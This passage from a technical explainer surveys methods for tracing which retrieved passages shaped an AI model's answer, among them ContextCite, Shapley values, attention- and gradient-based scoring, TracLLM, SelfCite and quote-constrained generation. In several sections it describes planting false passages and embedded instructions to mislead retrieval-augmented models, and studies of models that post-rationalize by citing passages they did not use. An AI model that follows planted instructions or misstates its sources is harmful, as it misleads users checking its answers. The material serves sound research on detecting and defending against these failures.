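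However, its predictions are poor. It predicts that removing one of the two passages will lower the probability from about 99% to 81%, but the actual probability stays at 95%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that linear fits become inaccurate when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking the predictions on a few altered contexts held back from the fit.

A copy of a fact affects the answer only in contexts that lack all the other copies, and each extra copy halves the share of such contexts. With three identical passages, the weight of each falls to 1.47, and with five it falls to 0.37. The LASSO penalty could then remove some of the passages.

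Removing sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In one of the paper's examples, the context says that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is removed, "he" refers to John instead.

ContextCite can also miss a source when the model relies on an earlier part of its own answer. If the answer says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the model can work out the age from the first sentence, so ContextCite may find no source for the age, even though the year of birth came from the context.

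### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. For documents, the calculation starts with an empty context, adds the passages one at a time and notes how much the answer's probability changes when each one arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, give the formula for *n* passages:

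φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of passages that doesn't include *i*, |*S*| is the number of passages in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the probability of the answer when the model has only those passages.

In the parental leave example, the two passages can be added in either order. If the handbook comes first, it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.95 and the article adds nothing. If the article comes first, it produces the whole increase. Averaging over the two orders gives each passage a Shapley value of 0.45. In log-odds, the value is 2.94, the same as the weight in the linear fit.

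For two passages, the two methods always agree when the fit covers all four contexts and has no penalty. With five identical passages, each has a Shapley value of 1.18 in log-odds but a weight of only 0.37 in the fit. Shapley values always add up to the total effect of all the passages, so copies divide the credit without losing any of it.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains that people regard this division as fair because it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, including that the scores add up to the total, that passages which contribute equally get equal scores, and that a passage which never changes anything gets 0. The paper is about valuing documents that contribute to a summary, and it treats the low scores of documents that repeat others as an advantage because they encourage people to write something new. A reader may want the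 opposite, since five independent documents that give the figure as 20 weeks are better evidence than one, but each of the five gets a lower score.

A Shapley value also hides how passages work together. In an earlier example, the assistant needed one passage to learn that employees apply to the personnel officer of their own office, and another to learn that the officer in Leeds is Maria Okafor. Suppose the probability of the answer is 0.95 with both passages and 0.05 otherwise. The scores in log-odds are then:

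| Situation | Leave-one-out | Linear fit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 0 each | 2.94 each | 2.94 each |
| The answer needs both passages | 5.89 each | 2.94 each | 2.94 each |

The linear fit and the Shapley values can't distinguish the two situations, though the difference matters to someone checking the answer. She can accept "20 weeks" after reading either passage, but she has to read both to confirm the name in Leeds. Only leave-one-out shows the difference, even though it failed to find the repeated passages. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) similarly proves that two identical AI models each get a Shapley value of 1/2, so a positive score doesn't show that a model adds anything the other lacks. An interface could display leave-one-out scores alongside Shapley values to tell these cases apart.

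The main practical obstacle is the number of runs. An exact calculation needs one for every possible set of passages or sentences, which means 1,024 for ten passages and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98 sentences. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore describes exact values as feasible only for small numbers of documents. With more documents, researchers average over a random sample of orders.

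*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids the repeated runs by scoring how well each source supports each key point of the answer, then computing exact Shapley values from those scores with ordinary arithmetic. This takes much less computation, but because the scores measure support, the results can be used to divide credit among supporting sources and not to identify which source the model used.

### Testing influence scores

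Researchers judge an influence score by whether it predicts what happens when they remove text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures. The top-*k* log-probability drop removes the *k* sources with the highest scores:

top-*k* drop = log p(*R* | *Q*, *C*) − log p(*R* | *Q*, *C* without the top *k* sources)

A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more. With the two matching passages, the top-1 drop is 0 whichever passage the method ranks first, but the top-2 drop is 2.94. Testing only the highest-ranked source could therefore make a good method look useless.

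The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. The researchers draw *m* random contexts, *v*₁ to *v*ₘ. For each one, they record the actual probability of the answer, *f*(*v*), and a prediction, *g*(*v*), which is the sum of the scores of the sources still present. Then

LDS = ρ( { *f*(*v*₁), …, *f*(*v*ₘ) }, { *g*(*v*₁), …, *g*(*v*ₘ) } )

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 if both lists put the contexts in the same order. For the four contexts in the parental leave example, the linear fit has an LDS of about 0.82. Leave-one-out predicts the same value for all four, so it has no ranking to compare.

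ContextCite did well on both measures. The researchers tested it on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections: questions about single Wikipedia articles, questions that draw on several documents, and summaries of news stories. With only 32 altered contexts, it matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, similarity of meaning, and the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, so a builder can't assume attention will work on a new model.

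ContextCite's predictions were less accurate for individual words than for sentences, probably because words depend on each other more than sentences do. A system that highlights phrases may therefore need more runs, or may have to highlight whole sentences instead.

Both measures define influence as the effect of removing text, but that effect may not show where a claim came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether it does and got much worse results. It used AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, to measure how well removal scores identify a claim's source. Across six models, leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667. Removing the whole context scored somewhat better, between 0.619 and 0.751. ContextCite, tested on one model with 64 altered contexts per claim, scored 0.507, with a plausible range of 0.413 to 0.605.

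The paper's explanation is that the model can often produce the same claim from another passage or from knowledge stored in its weights, so the probability hardly falls whichever source the claim came from. ContextCite may do better on larger models, but this result is a good reason not to treat a high LDS as proof that a highlight shows the true source.

### Using the model's attention

Attention weights are attractive because the model already computes them while writing. A model has many attention heads, small components that each distribute weights over the earlier tokens. Some heads track the source of an answer closely. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) shows a head in the model Vicuna that concentrates on the words in the context that contain the answer, and uses that head to attribute answers. Other heads attend to seemingly unrelated words, so averaging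 over all heads can be misleading.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe AT2, which learns how much to trust each head. The score of a source *s* is

score(*s*) = Σ θₕ × Aₕ(*s*)

where Aₕ(*s*) is the attention that head *h* gives to *s* while the model writes the statement, and θₕ is the learned weight of that head. AT2 learns these weights from ablations. The researchers took 2,000 examples, made 32 altered contexts for each and chose the weights that best predicted the effects. This cost about as much as 64,000 runs of the model, but a builder pays it only once. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

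AT2 did about as well as methods that use many ablations for every answer, even on a model where average attention did badly. It also worked when the training examples came from a general collection of instructions rather than from the target task.

Repeated passages cause problems here too, because each attention head has a fixed amount of attention, and two passages that could each supply the answer may split it. *AttnTrace*, by Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), handles this by scoring random subsets of the context and averaging the results, since the two passages will often end up in different subsets. It also counts only the tokens in each passage that receive the most attention, because an influential passage may contain just a few important words.

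In a test on finding planted text, AttnTrace reached a precision and recall of 0.95 and took about 10 seconds per answer, compared with 0.80 and more than 100 seconds for TracLLM. The AttnTrace paper also found AT2 less accurate than AttnTrace, possibly because the attention heads that matter differ between tasks.

### Using gradients

A gradient measures how much the model's output would change if one part of its input changed slightly. Software can compute the gradients for all the input tokens in one backward pass through the model. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients in a two-step method called MIRAGE, which is unrelated to the MiRAGE evaluation scores.

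First, MIRAGE finds the words of the answer that depend on the retrieved passages. At each position, it computes the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the passages, and measures the difference between the two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In "You can take 20 weeks", the difference should be large at "20" and very small at "can". MIRAGE keeps the tokens whose difference is more than one standard deviation above the average for the answer.

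MIRAGE then determines what the model would have written at each of these positions without the passages. If the model wrote "20" but would have written "12" without them, MIRAGE computes the gradient of p("20") − p("12") with respect to every token in the context, and cites the documents containing the tokens with the largest gradients.

On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE's results matched human annotators' judgments 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% after the researchers tuned it on 142 annotated examples. An entailment model with machine translation reached 84.2%. But the annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, so these figures don't show that MIRAGE finds the documents that influenced the answer.

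One of the paper's examples raises the same doubt. An answer about library alarms included the claim that entering a code on the keypad prevents false alarms. According to a retrieved document, the code stops the siren after someone sets it off by accident. The model's own citation and an entailment model both pointed to this document, but MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success, because the document doesn't support the claim. But if the answer's mention of the keypad came from that document, with the code's purpose wrong, MIRAGE missed a source that a search for influence should find. Ablating that document would help settle the question.

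### Making removal cheaper

AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out by combining several shortcuts:

- **Reusing earlier work.** Two versions of a context are identical up to the point where one lacks a passage, so the software can store the model's calculations for the shared part. In theory, this halves the work. In practice, it made scoring about 1.6 times as fast.
- **Starting with large pieces.** The software removes whole paragraphs first and then tests sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. On one collection, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. The shortcut could fail to match the sentence scores in a paragraph that states a fact twice, since each sentence would then score 0.
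- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family scores the large model's answer. The scores from a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) correlated at 0.94 with those from one with 70 billion, and even a model with 1 billion reached 0.88.

Together, these shortcuts make scoring more than 300 times as fast. Liu and colleagues report that scoring can then take one-thirtieth as long as writing the answer.

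*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives every token a variable that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (switched off), which makes the measured output a smooth function of these variables. Near the full prompt, a Taylor series can approximate this function, with terms for its slope, its curvature and so on. Backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients, gives all the slopes at once. The higher-order terms contain far too many numbers to compute, so the method estimates what it needs by probing the function in random directions.

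To estimate all leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε, the method needs a number of model calls proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε. That number doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Reducing the error tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, takes about 14 times as many calls. The researchers also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor.

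The guarantee holds only if the function is "stable", meaning that the higher terms of the series shrink fast enough. In tests on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, the terms shrank in a way consistent with stability, though larger models might behave differently. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary run, because it has to calculate derivatives.

AttriBoT and the sketching method are both good ways to compute leave-one-out scores quickly, but they don't fix the problem with those scores. The handbook and the news article would still get about 0 each.

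### TracLLM and planted passages

TracLLM reduces the computation needed to estimate Shapley values for long contexts by searching in groups. To find the *K* most influential passages, it divides the context into at most 2*K* groups and estimates a Shapley value for each. It keeps the best *K* groups, splits each in half and repeats until every group contains a single passage. For each group, it averages only the largest fifth or so of the changes in the answer's probability, because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning has no effect until the other links are present.

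Wang and colleagues prove that, with exact Shapley values, this search finds all the responsible passages when any one of them is enough to produce the answer, and also when the answer needs all of them. In both cases, *K* must be at least the number of responsible passages.

The researchers tested it by planting five false passages in a document collection for each question. Any one of the five was generally enough to produce the wrong answer. The system retrieved 50 passages, and each method had to identify the ones responsible. The table shows the results for a collection of Google search questions, where precision is the share of the identified passages that the researchers had planted.

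| Method | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Shapley values from 10 random orders | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite with 500 altered contexts | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| Giving the model one passage at a time | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.89 | 144.2 |

The low score for leave-one-out shows that repeated passages are a problem in practice as well as in theory. When five sources are interchangeable, removing one barely changes the probability of the answer.

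The simplest alternative did nearly as well as TracLLM in about an eightieth of the time. It gives the model each passage on its own and ranks the passages by how likely each one makes the answer. The test favors this method because each planted passage can produce the answer alone. The method would do badly on the question about the personnel officer in Leeds, where neither passage is enough by itself. A builder who expects mostly simple facts could reasonably start with this method and use TracLLM only for answers that no single passage explains.

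Asking the model for its sources worked fairly well here but failed when the planted text contained instructions. On a set of long documents with such instructions, this approach had a precision of 0.22, compared with 0.94 for both TracLLM and the one-passage method.

### SelfCite: training a model to cite what passes the test

The methods so far calculate influence after the model has written its answer. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use ablation during training instead, so that the model learns to produce better citations itself. The model writes a statement *r* and then cites a set of sentences *E* from the context *C*. Two tests determine how good the citation is:

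- Probability drop: log p(*r* | *C*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*). This is large if the model needed the cited sentences.
- Probability hold: log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C*). This is high if the cited sentences are enough without the rest.

Adding the two gives the reward:

reward = log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)

For "20 weeks", citing only the handbook gives a reward of 0, because the statement is just as likely with the handbook alone as with the news article alone. Citing both gives 2.94, and citing an irrelevant passage gives −2.94. The reward therefore accounts for repeated passages, but it encourages the model to cite every copy, even though the employee needs only one.

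Chuang and colleagues use the reward in two ways. The model can propose ten citations for each statement, and software keeps the one with the highest reward. The model can also be trained on pairs of answers that differ only in their citations, so that it learns to prefer the answer with the better citations. They started with a model that another team had already trained to cite sentences, and measured the results with citation F1, using GPT-4o as the judge.

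| Version | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.8 |
| Choosing the best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Training on pairs | 77.9 |
| Training, then choosing the best of ten | 79.1 |

Training hardly changed the correctness of the answers. ContextCite, applied to a related model, reached 64.3 with 32 altered contexts and 68.9 with 256. Chuang and colleagues think SelfCite does better mainly because it chooses among citations the model has proposed, while ContextCite has to estimate the importance of every sentence.

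During training, the citations with the highest reward tended to be slightly longer, and a model trained on them without correction learned to cite more text instead of better text. On one collection, its average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and its F1 fell from 64.1 to 60.5. The researchers corrected this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citation in each training pair, so that length no longer indicated which citation was better. With this change, F1 rose to 71.5.

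SelfCite bears on the dispute between the views because it trains a model on influence, and the model then scores higher on support. In these tests, the sentences that the model relied on were often the ones that backed its statements. But the F1 score doesn't measure whether the trained model's citations identify the sentences that influenced its answer. After training, the model writes citations without running an ablation for that answer, so each citation is a prediction of the result of an ablation. To measure influence, a builder still has to remove the cited sentences and check the effect on the answer.

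### Who can run these methods

All of these methods need more access to the model than an ordinary user has. The table shows what each one requires.

| Method | Access needed | Work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probability of a fixed answer | One run per passage, plus one |
| ContextCite | Probability of a fixed answer | At least 32 runs |
| AttriBoT | The same, from the model or a smaller relative | As little as a thirtieth of the time to write the answer |
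| TracLLM | Probability of a fixed answer, or many new answers | Often more than 100 seconds |
| AT2 | Attention weights | Less than one run, after costly training |
| MIRAGE | Gradients | Two runs, plus a backward pass for each selected token |
| Sketching | Gradients and control over attention | A number of calls that doesn't grow with the prompt |
| SelfCite | Permission to train the model | None beyond writing the citation |

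The developer of a closed model can use any of these methods, and so can a company that runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. A customer who uses a closed model through the developer's service usually can't see its attention weights or gradients, and may not be able to get the probability of a fixed answer.

Such a customer has two substitutes. TracLLM can have the model write new answers from altered contexts and measure how many words they share with the original. This works without probabilities, but it treats a change of wording as a change of answer. Wang and colleagues suggest running AttnTrace on an open model that stands in for the closed one. The scores then show which passages influence the stand-in when it processes the same answer. AttriBoT's high correlations suggest this may work for models of the same family, but they provide little evidence about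 a stand-in from another company.

The employee can't run any of these methods herself. If the interface lets her choose which documents to search, she can exclude the current handbook and ask her question again. The assistant will probably still say "20 weeks", because it still has the news article, and she could wrongly conclude that the handbook did not affect the first answer.

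## The view that answers should be assembled from marked passages

A builder can require the assistant to select a passage before it writes and to answer only from that passage, so the source is known from the start instead of being worked out afterwards. For example, the assistant might have to pick "New parents may take 20 weeks of paid leave" from the current handbook and then answer the employee from those words alone. The news article gives the same figure, so ablation has trouble telling which of the two the answer came from. Recording the selection before writing avoids this problem.

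Some of these designs also work with closed models, because selecting text and then writing from it takes only ordinary requests. Quotations are also easier to check. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, point out that a reader of an exact quotation only has to check that it isn't out of context. If the model has reworded the source, the reader also has to check the rewording. In their tests, checking took more than 40% longer when the quotations were paraphrased.

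### Forcing quotations to be genuine

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe GopherCite, an early system from the AI laboratory DeepMind. It answers a question in four steps:

1. It sends the question to Google Search and collects the top results.
2. A language model writes many candidate answers, each consisting of a claim, the title of a page and a quotation, in that order.
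3. While the model writes the quotation, software blocks any word that would make it differ from the page.
4. A second model, trained on 33,242 pairs of answers that people had compared, scores the candidates, and the system displays the best one.

The order in the second step means that the probability of an answer has two parts:

P(claim, quotation | question, pages) = P(claim | question, pages) × P(quotation | claim, question, pages)

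The model produces the claim first and then a quotation to support it. This works like post-rationalization, except that the quotation has to be real. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed to guarantee that the quotation is the reason for the claim.

Raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 Google search questions and 67% of 121 Reddit questions. When the system declined the roughly 30% of questions on which its best candidate answer scored lowest, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%. The restriction on quotations explains little of this performance. A version with the same restriction but without the extra training also produced genuine quotations, but it reached only 20.7% on the Reddit questions.

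Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply the same restriction in a more flexible way. They have aircraft maintenance in mind, where an answer must match the certified manual word for word. Their model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket. From then on, software works out the set *F* of tokens that would keep the quotation identical to a continuous stretch of at least one retrieved passage. If *l*(*v*) is the model's score for a token *v*, the new score is

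*l*′(*v*) = *l*(*v*) if *v* is in *F* or closes the bracket, and −∞ otherwise

A score of −∞ gives the token a probability of zero. Once the model closes the bracket, it can write freely again, so one answer can mix the model's own words with several quotations.

In the parental leave case, the model might open a bracket and write "New parents may take". *F* then contains both "20" and "16", because the two handbooks continue differently, and the method doesn't prevent the model from choosing the outdated figure. If the model quotes "They qualify after twelve months of service", the words match both handbooks, so the quotation doesn't identify its source. The method guarantees only that the quoted words exist somewhere in the retrieved text.

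The restriction is still useful. When three models put quotations in brackets without it, the share that was genuine fell as low as 37%, for one model on medical questions. With it, the share was between 98% and 100% for every model and every set of questions. The few failures seem to have happened when a model produced the bracket and the next letter as a single token, which the software didn't recognise as the start of a quotation.

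*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about computational linguistics papers using only text extracted from them. On a test set of 100 question-passage pairs, a small model trained for extraction came closer than much larger general models to selecting the words that people had marked. Selecting text may therefore suit a small, specialised model, though 100 pairs is a small test.

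### Choosing the text before writing

*Attribute First, then Generate* reverses GopherCite's order. The model first copies the spans of the documents that are relevant to the question, and software discards any span it can't find in the source. The model then sorts the remaining spans into groups, one for each sentence of the answer. Finally, it writes the answer one sentence at a time, using the next group of spans and the sentences it has already written. The highlights for each sentence are the spans in its group.

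This approach guarantees that the system chose the highlighted text first and instructed the model to express it. The model may still use other text, because in the prompting version it receives the marked spans with the surrounding text. Raters found 109 sentences that the corresponding highlights didn't fully support. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the highlight or the one next to it.

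Cherubin and Paverd (2025), of Microsoft, close this gap in *Highlight & Summarize*. To stop malicious users from manipulating a company's chatbot, they split the work between two components. A highlighter reads the question and the documents and extracts relevant text. Software checks that each extract is an exact, continuous piece of a document and meets a minimum word count. A summariser then writes the answer from the extracts. It sees neither the rest of the documents nor the question, so it has to guess what the user asked.

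With this design, the highlights are a complete record of the document text that reached the writer, so no ablation is needed to show that a passage outside the extracts didn't directly influence the writing. Such a passage may still have influenced the selection. For example, the news article about leave going up from 16 weeks to 20 could lead the highlighter to extract the sentence from the current handbook and leave out the article. The employee would then see no sign of the article, although it determined which handbook she was shown. The summariser can also add in-weight knowledge, since it is an ordinary language model.

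In the most accurate version, the highlighter first answers the question from the full documents and then looks for text to support that answer. The system discards the draft answer and passes only the extracts to the summariser. This limits what the summariser can use, but the highlighter selected the extracts to support an answer it had already reached.

### References that software fills in

When the source is a table or a database, the model can refer to values by name instead of copying them. In SymGen, a method that Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, the model receives data as named fields with values. It writes ordinary sentences but puts a field's name wherever its value belongs. If the company kept its leave rules in a table, the model would write "New parents may take *parental_leave.weeks* weeks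 of paid leave". Software would then replace the name with 20 and link the number to its cell.

SymGen guarantees that each linked number comes from the field its link points to. The model can't mistype the number, but it can name the wrong field. Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 basketball reports and found more than 99.5% of them correct. Searching the data for matching values after the report was written found the right field only 35% to 46% of the time, because a figure such as 30 may appear in many cells. The words between the references are unrestricted, so a report could give a player's points correctly but wrongly call them his season high.

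Commercial citation services use part of this idea. In Anthropic's Citations feature, software supplies the quoted text, much as SymGen fills in a value. The quoted text comes with its position, which identifies the handbook a repeated sentence came from. But the model still writes its own sentence, with access to all the documents. The developer gets a reliable pointer to real text, without a guarantee that the sentence follows from that text or that the model relied on it.

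Citations added after an answer is written can be unreliable, as they were in the "double-check" feature of Google's Gemini app in 2024. Google said at the time that the cited pages weren't necessarily the ones Gemini had used, and human annotators working for Worledge and colleagues found that the citations fully supported only 15.0% of Gemini's sentences. That figure is too old to apply to Google's current products. The researchers' own systems, which chose quotations first and wrote from them, had sound citations 95% to 100% of the time.

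### Genuine quotations that mislead

An exact quotation can still mislead readers about its source. Worledge and colleagues found an example in an answer about property rights in India that quoted "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The words came from a multiple-choice exercise that asked students whether the statement was correct.

In answers built from quotations, the researchers found only 3 bad citations out of 1,383, all of them quotations taken out of context. But they counted a citation as good if it supported at least one claim in the sentence, and a sentence that consists of a quotation passes that test almost automatically. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the system chose a fair or sufficient quotation.

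Menick and colleagues list cherry-picking among GopherCite's limitations. A system could quote a study that found an effect and omit several that failed to reproduce it. The quotation would be genuine and would support the claim. Readers can detect the problem only by seeing the omitted studies, but these designs highlight only the passages the system quotes.

Genuine quotations can also support false answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues think the format encourages such answers, because hardly any pages explain that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. Other true statements also lack a short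 quotation that supports them. For example, to show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to quote the occupations of all of them.

### Measured costs

Restricting a model may make its answers worse. The table compares each design with a similar system without the restriction.

| Design | Measure of quality | Restricted | Unrestricted | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
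| Signé and colleagues, with Llama 3.1 | Overlap with reference answers (ROUGE-L, 0 to 1) | 0.445 | 0.447 | 2.8 v 1.3 |
| *Attribute First, then Generate*, questions | Helpfulness, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 9.6 v 6.7 |
| Cherubin and Paverd, invented news and people | Correct answers | 95% | 94% | 8.7 v 0.8 |
| Cherubin and Paverd, biomedical questions | Correct answers | 89% | 86% | Not reported |
| SymGen with GPT-4, biographies | Overlap with reference texts (BLEU, 0 to 100) | 36.8 | 32.4 | Not reported |
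| SymGen with GPT-4, basketball reports | Overlap with reference texts (BLEU, 0 to 100) | 7.0 | 9.1 | Not reported |

The loss of quality is small on most of these tasks, and some restricted systems did better. A language model scored the correctness of answers from Cherubin and Paverd's system, while people rated helpfulness. The extra time is a more consistent drawback. Cherubin and Paverd's most accurate version took about 11 times as long as ordinary RAG, which a customer waiting for a chatbot would notice.

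Averages also obscure some weaknesses. Signé and colleagues gave their three models aerospace questions with the right passage and four distracting ones. For one model, the overlap between its quotations and the correct answers fell from 0.52 without the restriction to 0.39 with it, though the other two models' scores changed little. SymGen sometimes names a field that doesn't exist, so the reader sees "undefined" mid-sentence.

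Assembling answers from marked passages doesn't always improve support either. Raters found that the highlights from *Attribute First, then Generate* fully supported 94.4% of sentences in answers to questions, compared with 87.6% for a model that cited whole documents as it wrote. In summaries of several news articles, the highlights fully supported only 79.9% of sentences, compared with 89.3% for the other model. The highlights were far shorter than the documents, so they were less likely to contain everything a sentence said. But a summary also has to combine more material in each sentence, which gives the model more opportunities to add something unsupported.

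### Objections and replies

Answers made of quotations are often awkward to read. Worledge and colleagues compared seven systems on 480 questions, from bare lists of extracts to free prose. Annotators rated the freest answers as much as 200% more useful than the extracts, but the share of fully supported sentences fell by more than half. Answers made of quotations ranked between the two in usefulness. They averaged 57 words, against 33 for answers that condensed the same quotations. When the researchers asked for an explanation of the Episcopal Church that a third-grader could follow, the quotations contained the words "bicameral" and "synodical".

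Defenders of this view can reply that only the selected passages have to be verbatim, and the answer can then condense them. When a quoted answer fell short of the top rating for usefulness, its condensed version received that rating 89.6% of the time. The model wrote the condensed versions from the quotations without seeing the documents again, which preserved the record of sources. Readers of a contract or a pilot's checklist may want the original wording anyway.

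Questions that require inference are harder to answer this way. Asked whether two films had directors from the same country, the quoting system gave four accurate quotations about the films and their directors but didn't include the answer, "no". Of the unsatisfactory quoted answers to questions like this, 52.5% stated the premises without the conclusion. Cherubin and Paverd's summariser has a related difficulty because it isn't given the question. If an employee asks for the total of her annual leave and the national holidays, it will probably report both numbers without adding them. Cherubin and Paverd suggest that the highlighter could pass on a yes or no where the question calls for one. SymGen can add two fields inside a reference and keep the links to both, which works for arithmetic but not for reasoning in general.

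When a design allows free text between quotations, the model can state its conclusion there, and the brackets show the reader which part is the model's own. For the question about the Leeds office, the assistant could quote the rule about personnel officers and the line naming Maria Okafor, then add in its own words that the employee should apply to her. The design guarantees only the quotations, but the inference is short enough to check.

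Selection can also leave out text that the answer needs. If the highlighter extracts the sentence about 20 weeks and misses the one about twelve months of service, the summariser can't mention the condition. Marking only a phrase may leave out the words that give it meaning. In one version of *Attribute First, then Generate*, an entailment model accepted 48.9% of summary sentences when comparing them with the marked spans, and 83.9% when comparing them with the full sentences around the spans. Part of the difference may come from the model's trouble with ungrammatical fragments. Even so, marking whole sentences is a good idea.

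The opposite mistake is to select text when no passage contains an answer. About a tenth of the questions about invented news and people had no answer in the document. Cherubin and Paverd's most accurate version declined only 1% of these, while ordinary RAG declined 24%. Their version sometimes highlighted irrelevant or misleading text instead, so an employee who asks about a benefit the company doesn't offer could receive a genuine quotation about a different one. A small highlighter the researchers trained on similar questions declined 99% of the unanswerable questions, but the system using it answered only about 61% of the answerable ones correctly.

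Finally, the model can change the meaning of the spans as it joins them. Suppose it selects "New parents may take 20 weeks of paid leave" and "Employees may split their annual holiday into blocks", and writes "New parents may take 20 weeks of paid leave, which they can split into blocks." Both spans are in the source, and the model selected them before writing and used them both, but the sentence is unsupported because the second rule is about annual holiday. An entailment test on the finished sentence might catch the error, so a builder who adopts this view still needs the tools of the support view.

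## Do models cite the passages they used?

In most deployed systems, the model writes in its own words and adds citations as it goes. Readers naturally assume each citation shows where the model got the statement. If models reliably cited the passages they used, the support view and the causal view would mostly agree, because a citation that passed a test of support would also identify a passage that influenced the model. Tests since 2024 suggest that models often don't cite the passages they used, but the published rates vary widely and are harder to interpret than they seem.

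### What makes a citation faithful

Later studies build on a definition from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation of a document *a* for a statement *s* is faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. *a* is one of the documents that the system retrieved as context.
2. *a* supports *s*.
3. *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

A citation that meets the second condition is "correct". If the assistant takes "20 weeks" from the news article but cites the current handbook, its citation is correct but not faithful. If it misreads "up from 16", answers "16 weeks" and cites the article, the citation isn't faithful either, because the article influenced the answer without supporting it. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores the two properties separately. It compares the cited titles with a list of the right ones, then removes each document to see whether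 the answer or its citations change.

Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about post-rationalization, in which a model answers from knowledge stored in its weights and then looks for a passage that seems to fit. A model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany might cite a document that says so, and its output would be identical to that of a model that had used the document. If it instead cited a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" occurs there, a reader who opened that document would notice the mistake. Citations added in a separate step after answering are unfaithful by design, while those written along with the answer may be faithful but aren't guaranteed to be.

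Readers can't observe whether a passage influenced an answer, so researchers have proposed two checks that a faithful citation should pass. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or draw on another source. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should not change.

### The planting test

The second check led to an experiment in which the researchers plant words from an answer in a document that the model had not cited for them:

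1. The model answers a question from retrieved documents, with citations.
2. The researchers copy a short statement from the answer, such as "Emperor Penguin", to the end of another document.
3. The model answers again, and they check whether it now cites the altered document for that statement.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. When the researchers altered a document picked at random, the model cited it in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it had judged that document relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when it had cited that document for something else.

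The researchers conclude that post-rationalization is common, but the two higher figures are weaker evidence for this than the lowest one, because a document about penguins that ends with "Emperor Penguin" is no longer clearly irrelevant. Cohere's procedure may have contributed to the post-rationalization. The model first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them. This order makes it easy for the model to attach citations to an answer it has already written.

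### A repetition with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, they asked who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger was still in the context.

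They also added a control, because a model might cite the altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words. The attributable rate is the difference between two probabilities:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

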